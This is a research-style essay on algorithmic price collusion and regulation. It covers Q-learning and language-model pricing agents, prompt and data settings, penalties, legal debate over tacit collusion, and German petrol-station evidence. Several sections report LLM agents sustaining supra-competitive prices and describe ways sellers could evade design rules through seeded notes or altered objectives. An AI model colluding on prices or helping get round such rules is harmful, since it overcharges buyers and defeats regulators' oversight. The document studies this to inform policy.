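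Den Boer and colleagues conclude from their results that Q-learning gives no reason for alarm. They show that, after a forced price cut, strategies without collusion can produce the same price pattern that Calvano and colleagues read as punishment. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) forced one trained agent to raise its price, and the other cut its own, although it could have gained customers by keeping its price unchanged. These findings weaken the claim that the agents had learned a coherent scheme of punishment. They do not overturn the calculation that forced cuts in the original experiment lost money in more than 95% of cases, and whether a cut loses money is what matters to a seller considering one.

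A permanent minimum rate of exploration looks more promising than an early end to exploration. Den Boer and colleagues proved that, for any discount factor, there is a level of exploration above which the only equilibrium contains no punishment. A seller that often faces low prices at random has less to lose by provoking a punishment. In their market, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, one-round punishment is an equilibrium only if each agent explores in fewer than about 29% of rounds, and permanent punishment only if each explores in fewer than 52%. Their simulations with a fixed exploration rate could also produce substantially less collusion. Douglas and colleagues similarly found that identical bandits never settled on the high price if they kept choosing at random with a fixed probability.

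Such a minimum would itself expose buyers to high prices, however. For the two-seller market, den Boer and colleagues' formulas give limits of about 17.5% and 45%, so ruling out both threats would require each seller to choose its price at random in 45% of rounds. Half of those choices would be 10, so buyers would face the high price at a given seller in more than a fifth of rounds, even if that seller was trying to charge 8.

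### Learning from prices the agent did not charge

An agent can also learn without experimenting, by calculating what other prices would have earned. This was enough to bring Xu and Zhao's memoryless agents to the competitive price. In *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes call this synchronous learning and compare it with asynchronous learning, in which an agent updates only its estimate for the price it charged. The two methods lead to markedly different prices. Synchronous learning led to competitive pricing when agents gave no weight to future profits.

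In the worked case, when the rival charges 10, a synchronous learner's estimate of the value of charging 8 rises above 50 after eleven rounds if the learning rate α is 0.1, and after two if it is 0.5. With synchronous updating, the learning rate affects only how soon the seller undercuts, so a rule that required such updating would not need a numerical limit.

The calculation uses rivals' prices, so it would conflict with a ban on observing them. The competitive result also assumes that agents ignore the future, and patient agents with memory could use rivals' prices to retaliate.

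How an asynchronous agent explores may also affect whether it learns to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues reply that Asker and colleagues' asynchronous agents explore mechanically, while those in earlier work explore at random, and that asynchronous agents with random exploration do learn genuine collusion. A later paper by Asker and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), also studies how the learning procedure affects prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* reports that competitive pricing replaces collusion when exploration favours low prices. A regulator could therefore prescribe the direction of exploration as well as its amount, but sellers would bear the cost of the extra price cuts.

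### Different algorithms with the same task

All of these agents keep their estimates in a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set pairs of identical agents against each other in three simulated markets. They ran each combination 50 times and recorded how often prices ended up at or very near the competitive level:

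| Algorithm | Learning rate | Cheapest seller wins all customers | Same market, limited capacity | Similar but not identical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | 0.125 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deep Q-network | 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.0003 | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Proximal policy optimisation, fixed menu of prices | 0.00005 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Proximal policy optimisation, any price in a range | 0.00005 | 46% | 0% | 76% |

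A deep Q-network estimates the value of each price, as the table does. Proximal policy optimisation directly adjusts the probability of choosing each price, so exploration is built in. Soft actor-critic combines the two approaches and rewards the agent for varying its choices. Deng and colleagues attribute proximal policy optimisation's better performance to the way it explores.

That advantage did not appear in every market. The version that priced competitively in 76% of runs with differentiated products never did so when sellers had limited capacity. Replacing its continuous range of prices with a fixed menu, while keeping the same learning rate, reduced the 76% to 40%. The study classified results by price alone and did not test for punishment, so some of the high prices may have been mistakes, though they would still harm buyers.

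A rule that favoured certain algorithms would also have to account for firms' incentives. Deng and colleagues warn that if sellers learn a particular algorithm keeps prices high when everyone uses it, they might come to prefer that algorithm.

### Who is responsible for the settings

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* studies a game in which two designers each choose a learning rate, a fixed exploration rate and a discount factor for an agent, with ten possible values for each setting. The agents then compete for 40,000 rounds, and each designer receives its agent's average profit over all rounds, including losses from exploration. The study simulated all one million combinations of the two designers' settings, 40 times each.

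Only one combination of settings was an equilibrium, with each designer's choice the best reply to the other's. Both agents in it had a learning rate of 0.12, explored in about 28% of rounds and had a discount factor of 0.22. Their prices fluctuated and were only slightly above the competitive level. The most profitable combinations paired a patient agent that learned fast and explored often with a short-sighted one that learned slowly and explored little, and the short-sighted agent earned more. None of these combinations was an equilibrium, so at least one designer could always have gained by changing its agent's settings. The study therefore claims that high prices require coordination, and it proposes that firms show they tuned their agents for their own profit alone.

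If this is right, limiting a single parameter is the wrong approach. The competitive designers' learning rate of 0.12 is close to the 0.15 at which Calvano and colleagues' agents reached a profit gain of 85%, so a cap could hardly allow one and forbid the other. The two cases differ in their combination of settings and in how the designers arrived at it. Grondin and colleagues cite a 2024 Federal Trade Commission brief arguing that existing rules already cover agreements on such settings and the shared use of a pretrained algorithm.

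Other work supports the view that the early experiments assumed too much coordination. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* points out that the sellers use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule it tried performed better. It argues that this much synchronisation suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement. Grondin and colleagues had two agents reduce their exploration at different rates and found that the agents then struggled to reach high profits together. The agent that explored for longer usually gained at the other's expense, because it could still learn after its rival had settled on a strategy.

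*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reaches a different conclusion by changing what the firms choose. Each firm takes an agent that has already trained with another partner, and chooses the kind of pretrained strategy it uses and how fast it adapts to its new rival. The options include strategies that price competitively, strategies that collude but are easy to exploit, and strategies that collude and resist exploitation. The learning rate can be 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. A contest lasts 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every fifteen minutes.

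When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, both firms chose an exploitable collusive strategy with a learning rate of 0.5 in one equilibrium, and the profit gain was about 70%. In another equilibrium, with a gain of about 50%, firms mixed several collusive strategies and used all three learning rates. In either case, neither firm could do better by changing its choice alone. Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a finer range of learning rates and concluded that the high prices did not depend on firms coordinating their learning rates.

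The result depends on the market. With strategically chosen settings, collusion weakened but persisted when both sellers' costs fell to 0.8. It did not persist when only one seller's did, since the lower-cost seller had more to gain from undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had found a gain of 76% with an even larger cost difference, but they had given both agents identical settings.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies treat the cost of training. The orchestration study counts every loss agents make while learning against their designers, whereas Luo and colleagues assume pretraining costs nothing. The second assumption is more realistic for a well-equipped seller, because firms can train agents in simulation before deployment. But Luo and colleagues' pretrained agents had all learned with partners that shared their settings, so the study does not show that unrelated firms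 would produce the same starting strategies.

The equilibria found by Luo and colleagues suggest that a rule on learning rates may do little to prevent collusion. Requiring a rate of at least 0.5 would leave the equilibrium with the 70% gain intact, because it would remove only options that neither firm wanted. A cap of 0.05 would rule out that equilibrium, but firms could switch to the more robust collusive strategies, which generally did better with slower learning. Luo and colleagues did not test such a cap, so its effect on prices is uncertain.

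A narrow range of permitted values could help sellers coordinate. If unequal exploration makes high prices harder to sustain, as Grondin and colleagues found, then requiring every seller to use the same exploration schedule would remove an obstacle to collusion. Firms could also comply with the permitted values and change another part of the agent. Grondin and colleagues quickly restored high prices by using a more complex agent whose objective gave some weight to its rival's market share. No limit on learning or exploration would prevent that change.

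### A threshold for every market

The effect of a numerical limit depends on the size of the agent's task. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, with fifteen prices and a β of 0.000004, purely random exploration updated each cell of the table about 20 times on average. With 100 prices, the table has a million cells, and by the same calculation random exploration updates each one less than 0.1 times on average. A seller could thus weaken a rule on exploration by adding prices to its menu. The profit gain with 100 prices was still 70%.

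The level of exploration that rules out punishment also depends on profits. Den Boer and colleagues' 29% and the 17.5% for the two-seller market differ only because the sellers earn different amounts, since the algorithm and discount factor are the same. A floor of 20% would rule out the one-round punishment in the two-seller market but not in den Boer and colleagues' market. As den Boer and colleagues note, firms do not know these payoffs in advance, and a regulator is unlikely to know them better.

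The units of a learning rate differ between algorithms. In a table-based agent, the learning rate sets how much the newest experience counts, while in a neural network it scales each adjustment to the network's internal weights. Deng and colleagues' table-based agent had a learning rate 2,500 times that of proximal policy optimisation. A cap of 0.1 would forbid the table-based agent and permit every neural network in the study, whatever prices the networks charged. The cap would not apply to a language model whose weights no longer change.

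A regulator could still set a limit for one algorithm in one market by simulating the two together. It would have to repeat the simulation whenever the firm changed its price menu or demand shifted. Each simulation would show which prices the agent charges, so the regulator could judge those prices directly instead of inferring them from α and β.

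## Design settings of language-model agents

A limit on the learning rate applies only to an agent that is still learning when it sets prices. An agent built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of writing to answer text with text, usually isn't, because its developer trained it before any seller used it and its internal weights stay fixed while it sets prices. Sellers have begun to use such agents. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

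In one set of pricing experiments, ordinary software writes a prompt for the model in every period. The prompt contains the seller's goal, its unit cost, the prices, sales and profits of the last 100 periods, and the notes the model wrote in the previous period. The model replies with a price and a new set of notes. It retains nothing between requests, so it can learn about its rival only from the history and notes in the prompt.

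The settings of a table-based agent therefore have only loose equivalents:

| Table-based agent | Nearest equivalent in a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Observation | Market data in the prompt, and anything the agent can look up |
| Memory | Past periods listed in the prompt, and the agent's notes |
| Learning rate | None while the weights are fixed |
| Exploration | Sampling temperature, and any instruction to experiment |
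| Discount factor | An instruction about how far ahead to look |
| Starting estimates | The base model, and any history supplied in advance |

The base model matters far more to a language-model agent than the starting estimates in its table do to a Q-learning agent. The base model's training data include textbook accounts of competition and price wars, so the agent doesn't need a long period of trial and error. The main practical objection to Calvano and colleagues' experiment is that its agents learned slowly. That objection doesn't apply to language-model agents, which can reach high prices within a few dozen periods.

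### The wording of the prompt

Fish and colleagues placed two GPT-4 agents in a market modelled on the one used by Calvano and colleagues, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. They compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt ended with a reminder that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt encouraged risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

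Across 21 runs per prompt, each lasting 300 periods, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were substantially higher with the profit prompt, and in some runs they exceeded even the monopoly price. Agents with the profit prompt also answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more, so missing information did not explain the gap. Fish and colleagues report that their findings hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

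*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, but 24% of the runs using it ended at or below the competitive price. The undercutting prompt led to an average price below the competitive level. A regulator would have judged the undercutting prompt harmful after testing it on GPT-4, but would have approved it after testing it on DeepSeek.

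Instead of vetting every phrase, a regulator could require an explicit instruction not to collude. The evidence on this is contradictory:

- Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion. Prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to cost.
- Garra added a warning that the market was monitored. It removed more than half of the price increase, but six of seven runs with the profit prompt still ended above the competitive price.
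- Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, summarises the results of *Institutional AI* (2026), in which competing agents chose quantities instead of prices. A prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion there, whereas an external enforcement mechanism did.

The three experiments used different models, markets and wordings, so it is unclear from them which difference mattered. Across the experiments, the effect of the same kind of instruction ranged from useless to excessive.

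Instructions about how much to value future profit have more predictable effects. Keppo and colleagues put a discount factor in the prompt, where 0 means that only immediate profit counts. Two agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% above the competitive price when both had a factor of 0.95, and almost exactly the competitive price when both had a factor of 0. When one agent had 0.95 and the other had 0, the price was 10% above. With GPT-5-mini, the corresponding figures were 57% above, 29% below and 36% above. A higher discount factor therefore raised prices with both models, but the size of the effect differed. A rule that required sellers to tell their agents to pursue only immediate profit would be simple to write, but it would also forbid ordinary long-term aims such as building up a customer base.

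A prompt is easier to read than a table of estimates, and an inspector could ask for a copy. But the inspector could not tell from reading it what prices it will lead to, and the seller can rewrite it in seconds. Keppo and colleagues consider monitoring and verifying such instructions impractical at present.

### Market data and notes

In October 2026, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested which parts of the agent's input keep prices high. They started with two Gemini 3 Flash agents that saw 100 periods of prices, including the rival's, then varied the settings. Each version had five runs of 300 decisions per seller. The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

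| Change to both agents | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 |
| History cut to five periods | no reduction |
| Rival's price hidden | roughly half |
| History replaced by a summary | roughly half |
| Rival's price hidden, history summarised, and a new pricing plan only every 50 periods | 0.13 |

The summary had one row for each price the agent had tried, with the average sales and profit at that price. It covered as many periods as the full history but lost the order of events, so an agent could no longer see that a rival's cut had followed its own. A five-period history keeps that order. In the two-seller market, remembering one round was enough for a seller to punish an undercut, so it makes sense that five periods were enough here. The form of the history mattered more than its length, and a rule that only capped the number of stored periods would have achieved nothing in this market.

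Bichler and colleagues found a matching change in the agents' notes. When agents had the full history and could see rival prices, they discussed the rival in at least 96% of their notes, mentioning things such as a price war or the rival's likely response. When they had a summary and could not see rival prices, they did so in at most 6%. The researchers treat the notes as a record of behaviour, not as proof of how the model reached its price.

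Keppo and colleagues also found that limiting access to rivals' past prices lowered prices, but this worked much less well with a different model. Hiding the price history from one of two DeepSeek agents reduced their prices from 22% to 7% above the competitive level. With GPT-5-mini, the same restriction reduced prices from 57% to 42% above that level. The monopoly price in that market is only 31% above the competitive price, so the GPT-5-mini agents still charged more than a monopolist would.

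Agents can also avoid the restriction by learning from their own sales, as simpler agents do. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that had the full history with one that had a summary, in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Cost was 0.10 and the highest price customers would pay was 0.36. When both agents saw the other's price, the market price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 periods. When the agent with the summary could not see its rival's price, the average was 0.26, well above cost, and that agent took 71% of the profit. It had learned that it could charge high prices and still make sales, because its rival charged even more. These were single runs, so they show only that the outcome is possible.

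Notes are another loophole in any limit on memory. Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with one sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price. Luo and colleagues found that language-model agents given a more collusive history before play tended to keep prices high, or to restore high prices after being exploited by a rival. A seller could therefore obey a strict limit on market data and still supply a note, or an invented history, that keeps prices up.

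Capping the length of notes would do little to prevent collusion. In Lee's experiment, agents could write no more than 80 words per period, and some groups of sellers still obtained more than 70% of the gain from perfect collusion. A complete ban on notes would be clearer, but none of these experiments tested one.

The supply of market data is among the easiest settings of a language-model agent to regulate. The seller's software assembles the data before the model receives them, so a rule can list the permitted fields and an inspector can check them in a log. Bichler and colleagues recommend logging the model version, prompt, incoming data, notes, recommended price and any human override. They also suggest that platforms could supply only delayed or aggregated prices, similar to the proposal for simpler agents in the 2026 study of price timing. The platform could then enforce the restriction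 without inspecting each seller's agent, as long as the agent had no other source of prices.

### The choice of base model

Most experiments give every seller the same model, which real competitors may not do. Lee put four sellers in one market and varied the mix. The models were the cheapest available from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. All agents had the same prompt and saw the last 20 periods. Each of the eleven mixes had 20 runs of 200 periods, and Lee measured the last 50. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05:

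| Models used by the four sellers | Profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 |
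| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The profit gain, calculated as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, can be negative when prices are so high that customers stop buying. This happened in most of the GPT-only runs, where prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. Under an outcome rule based only on profits, these markets would have counted as competitive, although buyers paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

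Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee attributes the variation among mixes to where prices start and when they stop falling. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 periods, after which both models nearly stopped responding. When a rival newly undercut a Gemini agent in this later phase, the agent lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. High prices lasted with little retaliation, so a rule against punishing undercuts would miss much of the problem.

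Gemini agents held prices up, but in shared markets they earned less than Claude or DeepSeek agents, though more than GPT agents. In the markets Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79, a gap large enough to shift a good part of the profit to DeepSeek. Lee points out that a liability rule aimed at the firm that led prices up would miss the firms that profited most from the higher prices. Targeting the firm with the largest gain would instead penalize one that had only followed.

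Keppo and colleagues are more hopeful about diversity and propose that policymakers encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm. When they paired a language-model agent with a trained Q-learning agent, prices were only 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning agent had stopped learning, and 8% above if it continued. But when they paired their 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as with two identical models. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* also found similar levels of collusion whether or not the two agents came from the same provider. A regulator would therefore need to know in advance which differences work, and require those.

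A rule could list approved or banned models, and a seller's records would show which model it had requested. But the provider runs the model and can change it, so the records would not necessarily show which version the seller had received. Lee ran the experiment in two batches on consecutive days and could not rule out such a change. In the market shared by Gemini and GPT, the average profit gain was 5% on the first day and 65% on the second. With ten runs a day and eleven mixes to compare, that difference could be chance, but a regulator testing a model through the provider's interface would also have difficulty ruling out a change. Approvals would also become outdated quickly. Lee expects the ranking of the four models not to last, since the models on offer change every few months.

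### Temperature, tools and channels

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text. The same temperature can produce different amounts of variety in different models, even though it seems the natural counterpart of an exploration rate and is a single number that a log can record. All four models in Lee's experiment ran at a temperature of 1. Gemini and Claude each opened with an identical price in all 220 cases, while the opening prices of GPT and DeepSeek varied widely.

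A regulator couldn't always change the temperature setting. Lee notes that GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1, and Bichler and colleagues could not set the temperature for GPT-5.6 Terra when its reasoning was switched on. Temperature may still matter for sellers that share a model, since a lower temperature makes their choices less random and so more likely to match, but none of these studies isolated its effect on prices.

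Tools are easier to define. A data rule that removes prices from an agent's prompt would also have to cover its tools, because an agent with web search could look the prices up. A ban on a tool should still prevent its use after the seller changes the model, since no model can use a tool it can't access. But the ban's effect on prices can change, because a new model may use the remaining information differently.

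A ban on messages between competitors' agents would have the same advantage, since an inspector could look for the messages in the agents' logs. It would not have prevented the results described here, because the agents reached high prices without exchanging messages. *Institutional AI* cites earlier work in which language-model firms with persistent memory divided up markets between them, also without communicating directly. Fish and colleagues point out that information could also pass between competitors through the model itself, if its provider trained it on sellers' pricing requests. They ruled this out in their experiment by using requests that the providers did not train on, and they did not study how serious the risk is. A regulator could forbid providers to train on such requests, but it would have to inspect their data practices to check that they complied.

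### A penalty instead of a setting

Garra also tested an outcome rule on these agents. The simulated regulator ignored the prompt and the model, and deducted expected damages from each seller's profit:

profit the agent sees = profit earned − probability of detection × accumulated overcharge

The probability of detection depended on how far the average market price exceeded the competitive level. The accumulated overcharge grew while a seller kept its own price above that level. The agents did not know the formula and saw only their reduced profits.

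A simplified version in the two-seller market shows why overcharging pays less the longer it lasts. When both sellers charge 10 instead of the competitive price of 8, each overcharges by 2 on 10 units, which adds 20 to its accumulated overcharge every round. With a 10% chance of detection, the deduction is 2 in the first round, 4 in the second and 20 in the tenth. In the tenth round, each seller keeps 30 of its 50, the same as it would earn if both charged 8. From the eleventh round on, it earns less than if both charged 8.

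Garra compared the penalty with the prompt warning and with a third seller that priced at random around the old competitive level. Each combination had seven runs:

| Intervention | Price index, profit prompt | Price index, undercutting prompt | Runs above the competitive price, profit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Simulated damages | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
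| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The damages brought prices close to the competitive level with either prompt, so the regulator did not have to know which one a seller had used. With the profit prompt, the deduction averaged less than 5% of profit in the last 50 periods. Adding a third seller lowered prices further, but a new competitor is harder for a regulator to arrange than a fine.

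Seven runs with one model are weak evidence that the penalty works better than the warning. The simulation also made the regulator's job easier than it would be in practice, because the regulator knew the competitive price exactly and deducted damages in every period. Real damages usually come years later, if at all, and an agent that sees only its recent sales and profits could not account for them unless its owner included the expected cost in its data or instructions.

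Not every model would respond to a penalty deducted from its profits. Lee found no profit calculations in the plans of the GPT agents, which mostly followed their rivals' prices. A penalty might not change such an agent's behaviour, but its owner would still have to pay and would have a reason to change the prompt or replace the model.

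## High prices as a legal standard

A legislature could try something like Garra's simulated penalty in real markets by making it an offence to charge above the competitive price, even if the sellers never communicated. Lawyers debated whether to punish tacit collusion long before learning software set prices, and American courts and agencies decided against punishing it.

### The argument over tacit collusion

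Gal traces the debate back to the American antitrust scholar Donald Turner, who objected in 1962 on grounds of fairness. Turner argued that every firm, even in a competitive market, considers its rivals' prices and likely reactions, and that the law should not punish some firms for what it allows all others to do. By this reasoning, a firm with only a few rivals does nothing wrong by pricing in the same way.

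Turner thought governments should intervene in such markets. He later suggested regulating them without finding anyone at fault, and in 1968 a White House task force that drew on his work proposed breaking up the largest firms in highly concentrated markets.

Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge, took the opposite view in 1969, arguing that the Sherman Act could already reach tacit collusion. He reasoned that a seller that keeps its price high is in effect making its rivals an offer, that a rival that matches it accepts the offer, and that the two have therefore made an agreement.

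Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, rejected that conclusion in *Clamp-All Corp. v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988). He wrote that tacit collusion is lawful "not because such pricing is desirable (it is not)", but because a court order against it would be nearly impossible to enforce. Such an order would require a firm to set prices without considering how its rivals will react.

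In *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013), Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, argued for a law based on effects. He reasoned that a high price costs buyers the same whether the sellers reached it in a secret meeting or in silence, so a law meant to prevent that loss should base liability on the economic effects of coordinated pricing, not on whether the sellers communicated. Such a law could partly avoid Breyer's objection, because a court can fine a firm for its past prices without telling it how to think about future ones.

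In a 2014 review of Kaplow's book, Posner abandoned his own earlier proposal. A fine is a sensible deterrent only if a seller can tell which price would avoid it. The only clearly safe price Posner saw was cost plus a fixed markup. If every firm charged that, the government would in effect be regulating prices, as it once did for railways and electricity companies. He also worried that a newcomer charging the going price might be prosecuted, which could deter firms from entering markets that need more competition. Because any remedy would have drawbacks like these, he was no longer confident that punishing tacit collusion would do more good than harm.

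### What changes when software sets the price

Pricing software barely changes Turner's argument, since an agent that considers its rivals' reactions is doing what human sellers have always done. Gal finds the argument weak anyway, noting that the law already bars monopolists from some conduct it allows small firms, because the same conduct has different effects in different markets.

Breyer's argument is easier to challenge, because it assumes that a court cannot control how a seller thinks about its rivals, which is true only of human sellers. According to Clark and Ershov, authorities look for communication between firms partly because the pricing rules that people follow are hidden, and partly because it is hard to be certain that collusion caused a high price. Calvano, Harrington and their co-authors argued in *Science* in 2020 that pricing rules are no longer hidden when software sets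 prices, because an investigator can examine an algorithm in a way that nobody can examine a mind. A court could order a firm to remove rivals' prices from its algorithm's inputs, and then check that the firm had done so.

Gal accepts that an algorithm can be inspected, but replies that an order also has to leave buyers better off. Firms use rivals' prices for more than coordination. A rival's price increase may reveal a change in demand that the rival noticed first, and a firm deciding whether to develop a better product needs to estimate how much more than its rivals it could charge. If the law allowed algorithms to give rivals' prices some weight, it would have to specify how much. Gal asks whether an algorithm that relied half on rivals' prices and half on other factors, such as cost, would be legal, and finds no economic theory that provides the answer.

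Calvano and his co-authors compare their proposal to preventing algorithms from using data on race or gender. Gal considers the comparison incomplete, because a lender can make a good decision without knowing an applicant's race, but a seller needs to know what its rivals charge.

These objections apply mainly to design rules. A rule on the price itself would let the seller choose the weights, and software would make such a rule easier to obey. A firm can program a maximum price, or include the expected fine in the profit that its agent is set to maximise. Gal attributes the second idea to Beneke and Mackenrodt, and objects that it works only against illegal cartels, since tacit collusion carries no fine. If a legislature made the high price illegal, Gal's objection would no longer apply, but Posner's would, because the firm would still have to find out which prices are allowed.

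### A forbidden price zone

A rule could reduce this uncertainty by prohibiting only the most extreme prices. Gal considers a "red" zone made up of the highest price coordinating sellers could sustain and a fixed range below it. Firms could charge anything outside the zone. Gal thinks a narrow enough zone might benefit consumers without much effect on entry and investment.

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. If a regulator banned prices of 1.70 and above, agents that had settled at 1.78 would have to lower their prices, but they could all settle at 1.69, which is still nearly halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The limit might also help them coordinate by giving them all the same obvious target. But a limit this far above the competitive price would leave the regulator room for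 error, because it could be set 0.20 too high or too low and still allow the competitive price.

Gal nevertheless considers the zone impractical for now, because authorities cannot reliably distinguish coordination from other reasons for prices to rise together, such as higher demand across the industry. A fixed zone could eventually cover competitive prices if costs or demand rose, while the regulator would have to keep recalculating a zone that moved with the market.

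### Margins at German petrol stations

Field evidence on pricing algorithms is scarce, as Nazzini and Henderson complain, but one study shows the kind of evidence a court might see. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the prices on to consumer apps and websites. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market* to study the effect of pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

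No public list showed which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from changes in pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's authors, describe four signs:

- how often a station changed its price in a day;
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes;
- how strongly its price responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how strongly its price responded to local weather.

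For each sign, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station with a good manager might be more likely both to buy the software and to earn more. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each station would, because a brand's headquarters may help its stations with the cost of adoption for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one of them. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%.

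Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted. In 2023, Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40% compared with markets where no station had adopted. Ershov put it at 30% in a webinar after the study was published. The first version of the study, by Assad, had found 28% for markets with two stations. Between versions, the researchers changed how they identified adopters, which may explain part of the variation.

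Gal describes the early results as a price increase of 9–28%, but those figures were increases in margins, which are a small part of the price of petrol. In Assad and colleagues' January 2021 draft, when both stations in a two-station market adopted algorithmic pricing, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%. Prices rose by 4 cents, which is less than 3% if a litre costs €1.40.

Several findings suggest tacit collusion. Stations without competitors did not gain, as they should have if the software had merely improved forecasts of demand. Where all the stations in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow an increase. In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with agents that learn slowly.

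The data do not show what the software was doing. Clark and Ershov do not know whether competing stations used the same product, and recommend a census to find out. If they did, a common supplier might have coordinated their prices. An immediate response to a price cut could also come from a simple instruction to match competitors, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015. Brown and MacKay's model shows that such instructions can raise prices without any learned collusion. If some brands changed their pricing policy in other ways when they introduced the software, the estimates would attribute the effects of both changes to the software. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the fuel brands or software firms.

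An outcome rule would not require a court to settle all of this, since the higher margin would be enough. But the study compares margins with those in markets without the software, not with the competitive level. Prices in those markets may already have been high, since Germany made stations report their prices partly because of concern about tacit collusion. The results are also averages over many markets, so they can't show that two particular stations overcharged. With a typical margin of about 8 cents per litre, a 3-cent error in a station's estimated costs could hide nearly the whole effect or make an innocent station look guilty.

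*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could choose whether to let a trained algorithm set their prices. The experiment produced only limited evidence that algorithms encourage collusion when their use is voluntary. The paper notes that people are often reluctant to rely on algorithms. That reluctance would matter in markets like the German one, where a single station without the software was enough to prevent the increase.

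### Finding the competitive price

To say that a price is too high, a court needs a benchmark. The competitive price in the two-seller market was easy to find because the costs and sales were given. An investigator who sees two sellers charging 10 has to estimate them. The table below keeps the sales figures from the original example and changes only the unit cost:

| Unit cost | Rival charges 10: profit from charging 10 or 8 | Rival charges 8: profit from charging 10 or 8 | Competitive price |
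|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 or 60 | 10 or 30 | 8 |
| 7 | 30 or 20 | 6 or 10 | 8 or 10 |
| 7.8 | 22 or 4 | 4.4 or 2 | 10 |

If the cost is below 6, the only competitive price is 8, and if it is above 7.5, the only competitive price is 10. Between 6 and 7.5, both prices are competitive, because neither seller gains by changing its price alone when both charge 8 or when both charge 10. An investigator who estimated the cost at 5 when it was 7 would punish two sellers for charging 10, a price neither had any reason to cut.

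Demand matters as much as cost. Suppose the cost is 5, but some customers are loyal, so a seller that undercuts its rival by charging 8 sells 16 units instead of 20. Undercutting now earns 48, less than the 50 from staying at 10, so 10 is a competitive price again. As long as both sellers charge 10, nobody can observe how many customers an undercut would attract. The investigator therefore has the least evidence about demand where prices have been most stable, which is also where collusion would be most successful.

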